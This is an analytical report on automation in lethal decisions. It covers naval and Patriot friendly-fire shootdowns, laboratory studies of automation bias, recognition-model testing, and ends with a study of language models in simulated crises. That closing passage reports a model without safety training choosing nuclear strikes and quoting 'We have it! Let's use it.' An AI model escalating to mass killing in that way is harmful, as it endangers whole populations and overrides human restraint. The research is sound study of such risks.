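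The airliner's track number also changed. Vincennes first called it 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The computers correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Some later analysts suspect that someone in Vincennes asked about 4474 and got readings from the wrong aircraft. The tapes provide some support for this. An operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and Vincennes afterwards reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been doing about 380. But the same message gave a height of 7,800 feet, which fits neither aircraft at that moment, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link. The tapes did not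 record which tracks the captain and his chief air-warfare adviser had called up, so the question remains open.

The reported descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer who reported it most insistently had a readout that showed a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that he was sure an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty thought he might also have read out the falling range as the altitude. The adviser beside the captain passed the report on without checking it against his own readout. The four large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

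The public first heard the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

People supplied the F-14 label, because Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, and the captain turned the key. The tapes contradict some retellings, in which the computer mistook the airliner for a fighter or decided to fire at it. After the captain turned the key, the crew still had to complete a series of manual steps that an automatic engagement would not have required, and they fumbled them. The officer responsible for air defence repeatedly pressed "engage" without first selecting a weapon, and the missile supervisor asked for a guidance radar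 more than 20 times before the system assigned one.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. This finding supports only trusting the sensors on height and IFF, though people sometimes quote it as an argument for automation. A doctrine statement set to fire at any track that closed from Iran and ignored warnings would have destroyed the same airliner, perhaps sooner. The crew had planned to fire at 20 miles, but the captain waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. Nobody used the extra minute and a half to check its height.

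The senior officers who reviewed the investigation report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report alone was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. He noted that the aircraft was still approaching, silent and unidentified, and that the captain had less than five minutes after first hearing of the aircraft. Fogarty put the time at about 3 minutes 40 seconds, much of which the captain spent dealing with the gunboats.

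The captain of Sides saw that the same aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He considered that its course would not bring it close to his ship, that it was emitting no detectable radar signals and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as an Iranian airliner. This shows that the available data allowed a correct judgment, but it isn't a fair test of the two crews, because Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

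*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that includes Vincennes, looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. The ship's screens fit that argument, since Crowe himself recommended redesigning them to separate crucial information from the rest and to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The shootdown also led the Navy to study how crews make decisions under stress.

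### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The crew of the USS Vincennes made mistakes in 1988 even though their computer's data were correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers of the US Army's Patriot missile system made mistakes that their crews did not catch in time.

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the software classified objects by their flight characteristics, using criteria broad enough to cover the many such missiles in service around the world. A jet descending to land could meet these criteria, and the inquiry thought that the Army should have narrowed them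 to match the missiles Iraq possessed. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the failure of the Tornado's IFF among the contributory factors.

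The inquiry also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, with much of its communications equipment still in transit. The phrase does not mean that the computer fired by itself. The crew had little information about the surrounding airspace beyond what their own radar gave them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

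On 2 April a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system itself fired, according to Scharre's account in *Army of None*. A Patriot computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because neighbouring Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order removed the last barrier to firing, and the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit White's aircraft, which was where the missile was supposed to be.

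The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war and judged it a substantial success against missiles. But the board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) worked badly, that batteries could not combine their data with data from other sensors, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the problem behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

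Part of the mismatch was the ratio of missiles to aircraft. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, citing the board's summary, reported that Patriots appear to have shot down nine ballistic missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, less than half a per cent would have been false. A crew taught to trust the computer in such a war would be badly prepared for the conditions of 2003.

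John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) puts more weight on the crews. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years, argues that automation changed the crew's job from operating the system to supervising it, and that the Army mistook this for an easier job. Crews practised set drills and learned the correct response to each symbol, but got little practice in judging whether the symbol was right. Supervising well takes more expertise, because the operator has to know how the software goes wrong and stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. If a crew lacks that expertise, Hawley argues, a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice.

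This is an expert's judgement, since nobody ran the same engagements with better-trained crews. But it fits the Tornado case closely. A person approved that shot, so the battery was formally under human control, but the approval added little protection because the crew lacked the information and training to question the computer. Better training alone might not have saved White, because the officer who readied the launchers did not realise that the system would then fire.

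### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The missiles destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

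The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Houthi forces, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Recent events made the mistake more plausible. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had arrived in the Red Sea a week before and had launched its first attack on Yemen hours earlier. The Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and real anti-ship missiles. The crew of the second jet felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed and watched the missile fall into the sea.

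The Navy's summary, which Seawaves reproduces, attributes the misidentification to too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Vincennes had lacked it too. When an officer there called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, the captain only raised a hand in acknowledgement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use "Bittersweet," the code word for possible friendly fire.

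The published findings concern what the crew believed and how they had prepared. They do not indicate that Aegis selected the jets on its own, or that decades of work on displays and training since Vincennes had removed the danger of a crew under attack seeing another attack where there was none.

### How the causes compare

| Case | Classification | What people expected | Equipment | Preparation | Links with other units |
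|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Correct | A fighter that would fly past | Gun in stand-by, automatic tracker broken | Gun operator absent | Worked |
| Vincennes | Wrong, by people | An Iranian air attack | No height on large screens, IFF window left behind | Inexperienced air-defence coordinator | Two numbers for one aircraft |
| Patriot and Tornado | Wrong, by computer | A missile attack | Criteria too broad, no IFF reply | Crew taught to trust the system | Very limited |
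| Patriot and F/A-18 | Wrong, by computer | A missile attack | False track, automatic mode | Launch order misunderstood | Sensor data not combined |
| Gettysburg | Wrong, by people | More Houthi missiles | Equipment failures | Little training with the carrier group | Poor cohesion |

The common factor in all five incidents was what the crews expected. Stark's officers had watched Iraqi aircraft fly past before and assumed that this one would too. The crews in the other four incidents expected an attack and thought they saw one. Telling crews to fire sooner would have helped Stark but made the other incidents more likely. The rules that the Navy tightened after Stark were in force when Vincennes fired, and Fogarty listed the memory of Stark among the influences on the Vincennes captain's decision.

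Poor communication links between units contributed to most of the mistaken shots. The links to the USS Stark worked, but the ship was still hit after its crew had received accurate warning for an hour.

Whether the second check uses different evidence from the first matters more than whether a person or a computer has the last word. The cases do not support a general rule favoring either, since the crew of Vincennes could have used the Aegis data to correct their mistake, and a better-informed Patriot crew could have corrected the computer's. Suppose a computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, and a person with independent information, such as a flight plan or another radar, catches nine of every ten mistakes. Together they would fire at one friendly aircraft in 10,000. A person who approves every shot but has only the computer's symbol to go on would catch none of the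 mistakes, and the rate would stay at one in 1,000.

### Why accidents do not give error rates

Accident investigations examine failures, not the occasions when a crew correctly held fire, so their reports contain the mistakes but not the number of chances to make one. The Patriot record shows how much the error rate depends on that missing number. Patriot batteries shot down nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent of targets shot down. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two shootdowns give a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with about 60 Patriot units in the theatre, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the rate lower than one in a million. The first rate is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an alarm, and the last to a pilot who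 has to fly past a battery.

These figures cannot be compared directly with an error rate for crews without automation, because nobody measured how often such crews would have made the same mistakes in the same airspace. The totals also leave out near misses unless an accident brings them to light. For example, the public knows about the third aircraft that Gettysburg targeted because the ship had shot down another one that night.

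Investigators are better at finding causes than at judging how much each one mattered. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado named about eight contributory factors, and the aircraft might have been saved if any one of several had been absent. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was at the time, among dozens of other tracks and voices.

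In most of these inquiries, a military was also examining its own conduct. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy, and Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran, which had not provided the flight recorder or access to the wreckage. The findings based on the tapes deserve more confidence than the judgements about what was reasonable, and several of those findings were embarrassing to the Navy.

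Even good decisions are recorded mainly when an accident is investigated. The captain of USS Sides decided that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. Investigators recorded his decision only because another ship shot the aircraft down a minute later.

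## Experiments on people who supervise machines

The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 approved the shot without correcting the computer's mistake. Many rules for automated weapons nevertheless treat a person who can refuse or stop an attack as a safeguard. Psychologists can test that assumption by giving many people the same wrong advice and counting how often they follow it, which accident investigators cannot do.

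Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, such as firing at a friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as overlooking a missile on the radar screen.

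A person who follows a machine's wrong advice is not necessarily biased, because even a very good adviser is sometimes wrong. To demonstrate bias, an experiment must give people usable evidence against the advice and show that they neglected it.

### What a mostly reliable aid does to its user

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and told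 them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave six wrong instructions.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the monitor did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
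| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the monitor followed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though checking the gauges or map would have exposed the mistake. They still did better overall than students without it. In these figures, students without the monitor did better only on the events where it failed, although according to the abstract of the 1999 article they outperformed those who had it.

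The monitor improved performance by about 13 percentage points on ordinary events and worsened it by about 52 points on the events where it failed. At those rates, it would be worth having if it failed on fewer than about one event in five. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for pressing buttons in a laboratory but not for a weapon, where one wrong instruction could kill more people than many correct ones save.

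The students underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent on average when the true figure was 94 per cent, but they still followed its wrong instructions. Asking operators whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will check it. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

The same problem arose in a Navy project on how a controller might redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight towards a target that has just appeared. For *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave them a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile once with a computer's ranking of the candidates and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was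 wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate, and students with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a correct one. This is weaker evidence of bias than the flying experiment, because the students with the wrong ranking also had a harder problem, with an extra fact to account for. The paper reports no comparison group that had the same intelligence information without the ranking.

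### Advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone campaign with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants were shown pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. They answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

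When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online adults 67 per cent. After a disagreement, accuracy fell from 72 per cent on first answers to 54 per cent on final answers among the students, and from 65 to 41 per cent among the online adults. The loss of accuracy over the whole task was about half as large, because the robot agreed in the other half of the rounds and almost nobody changed an answer in those.

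Students who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't. Participants were also less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The robot's appearance made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its answers as text changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time, and a talking humanoid did so 68 per cent of the time.

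The experiment shows how easily advice can reverse a lethal decision, but it does not clearly show that the participants were unreasonable. The robot had admitted that it could be wrong, but it had also told them that it was programmed for this kind of image. They could not check its answers and never learned who had been right. If a person who is right 72 per cent of the time works with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person should usually accept the robot's answer when they disagree. Such a pair would disagree in about 32 per cent of rounds, and would have six or more disagreements in 12 rounds about one time in six. The six disagreements that participants saw therefore gave them little reason to suspect that the robot was guessing.

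An officer who has to approve a target from the same unclear picture as the software would be in a similar position, and being more sceptical would not help much.

### Who changes their mind, and when

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

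How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

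Other differences were small. Harder rounds raised the rate by three or four percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about two. The harder rounds combined less time with a more hidden aircraft, so their effect cannot be attributed to time pressure alone. People also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser was described as well tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI.

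Changing an answer is not in itself automation bias, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. Among those who scored poorly in practice, about half of the changes made by people with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for people with the most. Experience with AI seems to help people choose when to follow a machine, as well as how often.

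Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and computer-generated faces, which suggested that AI more easily misled people who viewed it positively.

### Military cadets and the rejection of good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9 per cent. In many of those rounds the advice was correct, so participants could not make this mistake. For the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per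 cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but it would have done little to help the Patriot crews of 2003, who had been trained to trust the system.

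Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians, after more exposure to AI tools. The study is good evidence that some future officers are harder to mislead than other people their age, but weaker evidence that a course could have the same effect on anyone else.

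The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. It can also cause deaths, for example if a crew overrules a correct "friendly" label. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45 per cent, and conclude that this error is far more common than automation bias.

Those figures are probably much too high. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it appears to include those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Somebody who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The advice was correct in about 800 rounds, and the paper counts 718 of these as rejections, a rate of nine in ten that is hard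 to believe. Algorithm aversion may well be common, but this experiment is not a reliable measure of its frequency.

Kahn and colleagues also cite Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner. The official inquiry only partly supports this, since Aegis had the right data but did not identify the aircraft's type.

### Remedies

Adding a second person made no difference to the number of errors of either kind when Skitka tested 144 students on the same flying task with the same kind of fallible monitor. Of these students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The second member of each pair helped to watch the instruments while doing arithmetic, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen also made no difference, nor did telling students beforehand that they must verify.

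The only measure that worked was training that explained automation bias and how to avoid it. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, and they overlooked unannounced events as often as everyone else.

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable, and not because feeling accountable made them careful. Some pilots falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected, which is a reason to prefer recorded data to a crew's recollections when investigating a mistaken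 shot.

Another proposal is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's advice. The drone and aircraft experiments all did this, and in the drone experiments most people still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. None of the experiments repeated the task with the advice shown first, so they cannot show whether the order helped. Holbrook and colleagues go further and suggest enforcing a period of deliberation or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which, although the task was planning healthy meals, such measures reduced overreliance on AI. An early commitment would at least leave a record of how often operators and software disagree, which a commander could use to spot a crew that always defers.

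Designers can also change what the computer displays. Cummings and Guerlain let the computer do the tedious work of eliminating missiles that were unfit for the job, but removed its ranking of the rest. They cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended that any aid that is not perfectly reliable should show the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot.

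The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which included work on displays, because of the Stark and Vincennes incidents, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a prototype for commanders who have to make quick decisions in ambiguous situations. The prototype supported two ways experienced people reason: recognising a familiar pattern and building an explanation that fits the evidence.

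*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* reports a test with eight expert Navy teams in demanding coastal peacekeeping scenarios. Even experienced officers occasionally lost track of the situation with their existing equipment. Teams exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening when they also had the prototype. This is an encouraging but indirect sign of better understanding, and the sample was small. The test compared two sets of displays rather than right and wrong advice, so it is better evidence about preventing confusion like that aboard the USS Vincennes than about automation bias.

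### From the laboratory to the crew

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers with at most a couple of hours' training, and none were under fire. The students in the Tomahawk experiment worked from a sheet of paper, whereas the computer interface that Cummings describes had a map of missiles and targets, a time bar and messages to deal with. Real crews know their equipment far better, but they may be frightened, exhausted or under orders to act fast. The results from cadets suggest that suitable people make fewer errors of commission than the public, though those from professional pilots and Navy teams suggest that experience does not remove the problem.

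Laboratory aids also fail far more often than a weapon that has passed its tests should. Skitka's monitor failed on 12 events in 100, and Holbrook's robot gave random advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a system succeed a thousand times may therefore be less ready for its first mistake than a student warned to expect several.

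None of these experiments tested a true veto, in which the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. This is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Cummings and Guerlain use, one step above a machine that waits for approval. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does nothing, while one that allows only a veto, such as Aegis in Auto-Special, fires. Skitka's students missed about 40 per cent of the events for which no alarm sounded, so a safeguard that relies on someone noticing a mistake unprompted is probably weaker than one that requires approval.

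Automation bias closely fits only one of the five accidents, the loss of the Tornado. The crews' expectations played a part in all five, but none of these experiments varied participants' expectations by telling some that an attack was imminent and others that there were probably many airliners in the area.

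## Tests of target recognition and simulated wars

How closely a person needs to watch a machine depends on how often the machine is wrong, and in what conditions. Developers can measure this for target-recognition software by testing it on pictures whose contents they already know. Software that advises leaders in a crisis is harder to score because there is usually no agreed right answer, so researchers give language models imaginary crises and record the models' choices.

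### How developers score a recognition model

Developers usually start with a recognition model that has already been trained on hundreds of thousands of everyday photographs. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of pictures from the intended job. They keep some labelled pictures back for testing, because a model can do well on pictures it has trained on and still fail on new ones.

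A detection model draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score. Testers compare this box with one that a person drew by hand, using

overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

Suppose a person draws a box 9 metres long around a tank, including the barrel, and the model draws a box of the same height around only the 6-metre hull. The overlap is 6/9, or 0.67. This is a hit in a test that requires an overlap of 0.5, but a miss in one that requires 0.75.

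Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Testers combine the two in a single figure, average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A model that found every object without a false alarm would score 100 per cent.

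In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The footage was never public, so no model could have trained on it. The best model reached an average precision of 29 per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5. On a stricter measure, every model used without fine-tuning scored at least 58 per cent for people who appeared large in the frame, but none scored above 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air.

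These figures are for models trained on civilian pictures, not for any weapon in service. Some of the low scores came from boxes that left out a tank's barrel. The test also put tanks, cars and vans in one class, "vehicle", so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could tell a tank from a van. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need to train such models on military pictures.

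### When conditions change

Fine-tuning can improve a model for one viewpoint and harm it for another. When Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized detector on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on aerial test images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on ground-level ones. All the aerial test images came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so landscape and weather may explain part of the difference between the two views.

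The best-known military example, from 2021, is an experimental US Air Force targeting program that did well in perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that the program had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and testers then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, worried more about the false confidence than the low accuracy, because an operator who saw "90 per cent" on a screen would have had no warning.

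Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, had described the cause in a 2020 report, which Fudzilla summarises. A model becomes brittle when its training data contain too many pictures from one viewpoint and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can collect the missing pictures, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind.

Figures from 2024 suggest that weather causes similar trouble. The American system Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times takes these numbers from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they apply to software that is now at least two years old. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven in use in 2026.

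More recent laboratory work helps to explain such drops. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, which they gradually covered with grey bars, streaks or dots. Scattered streaks and dots, simulating rain and snow, reduced accuracy more than solid bars did. With 80 per cent of the picture covered, one model lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy to bars and 60 to rain. A test in clear weather would not have shown the difference between two other models, which both scored 34.8 per cent on clear pictures. As the snow thickened, one kept 60 per cent of that accuracy on average and the other only 38 per cent.

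In the same study, a light form of fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent but cut the share of that accuracy it kept in snow from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before fine-tuning and 32 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore did not make the model worse in snow, but it made the clear-weather score a much more misleading guide to performance there.

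Camouflage and deception are harder to test for than weather because the enemy chooses them and can keep whatever works. Netting breaks up the outline a model uses to recognize a tank, and a plywood decoy imitates that outline. An enemy who captures a weapon or trains a similar model can try thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one sharply lowers the model's recognition score, even if the pattern would not fool a person. Testers can include every trick they know about, but the results are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform against a new one.

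A partial remedy is to have a model give no answer when its confidence is low. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian classifier that works this way. On pictures from an unfamiliar source, it gave no classification for 25 per cent of minivans, up from 2.4 per cent. This method works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, which did not happen in the Air Force test.

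### How many alarms are right

A model can perform as well in battle as in testing and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of targets (its sensitivity) and rejects 99 per cent of everything else (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are correct among 200 objects depends on how many of those objects are targets.

| Targets among 200 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
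|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 33% |

A test set in which half the pictures show tanks resembles the top row, while a road with one missile launcher among 199 lorries and buses resembles the bottom row. On that road, two in three of the weapon's alarms would be false. For nine in ten to be correct, developers would have to cut false alarms from one per 100 harmless objects to about one per 1,800.

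Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alarm would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, about 98 per cent of the confirmed alarms on that road would be right.

### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a weapon has passed every one of n trials, and its true chance of failing a trial is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, which is approximately

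p = 3/n

To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 times, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 live trials a day, this would take more than four years. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent, and neighbouring frames of a video are not. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from 80 videos. If a model had made no mistakes on them, treating each frame as a trial would put its failure rate below 0.09 per cent, but treating each video as a trial would put it only below 3.75 per cent.

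Computer simulation can run millions of trials cheaply, but the results apply to the simulated world and may not hold under real conditions that its designers left out. A software update that changes how the model behaves also makes earlier test results weaker evidence. The Pentagon requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but no affordable number of live trials could demonstrate very low failure rates in every kind of weather and against every trick an enemy might try. Testing supports much stronger claims about a weapon with a narrow job in a stable setting, such as one that shoots at fast objects over open sea.

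### Language models in simulated crises

Planning software can make mistakes that are harder to spot than a misidentified tank. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI algorithms wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. An expert can recognise that plan as wrong, but it is much less clear what would count as wrong advice on whether to threaten another country.

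*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight copies of a language model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The team ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." They made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

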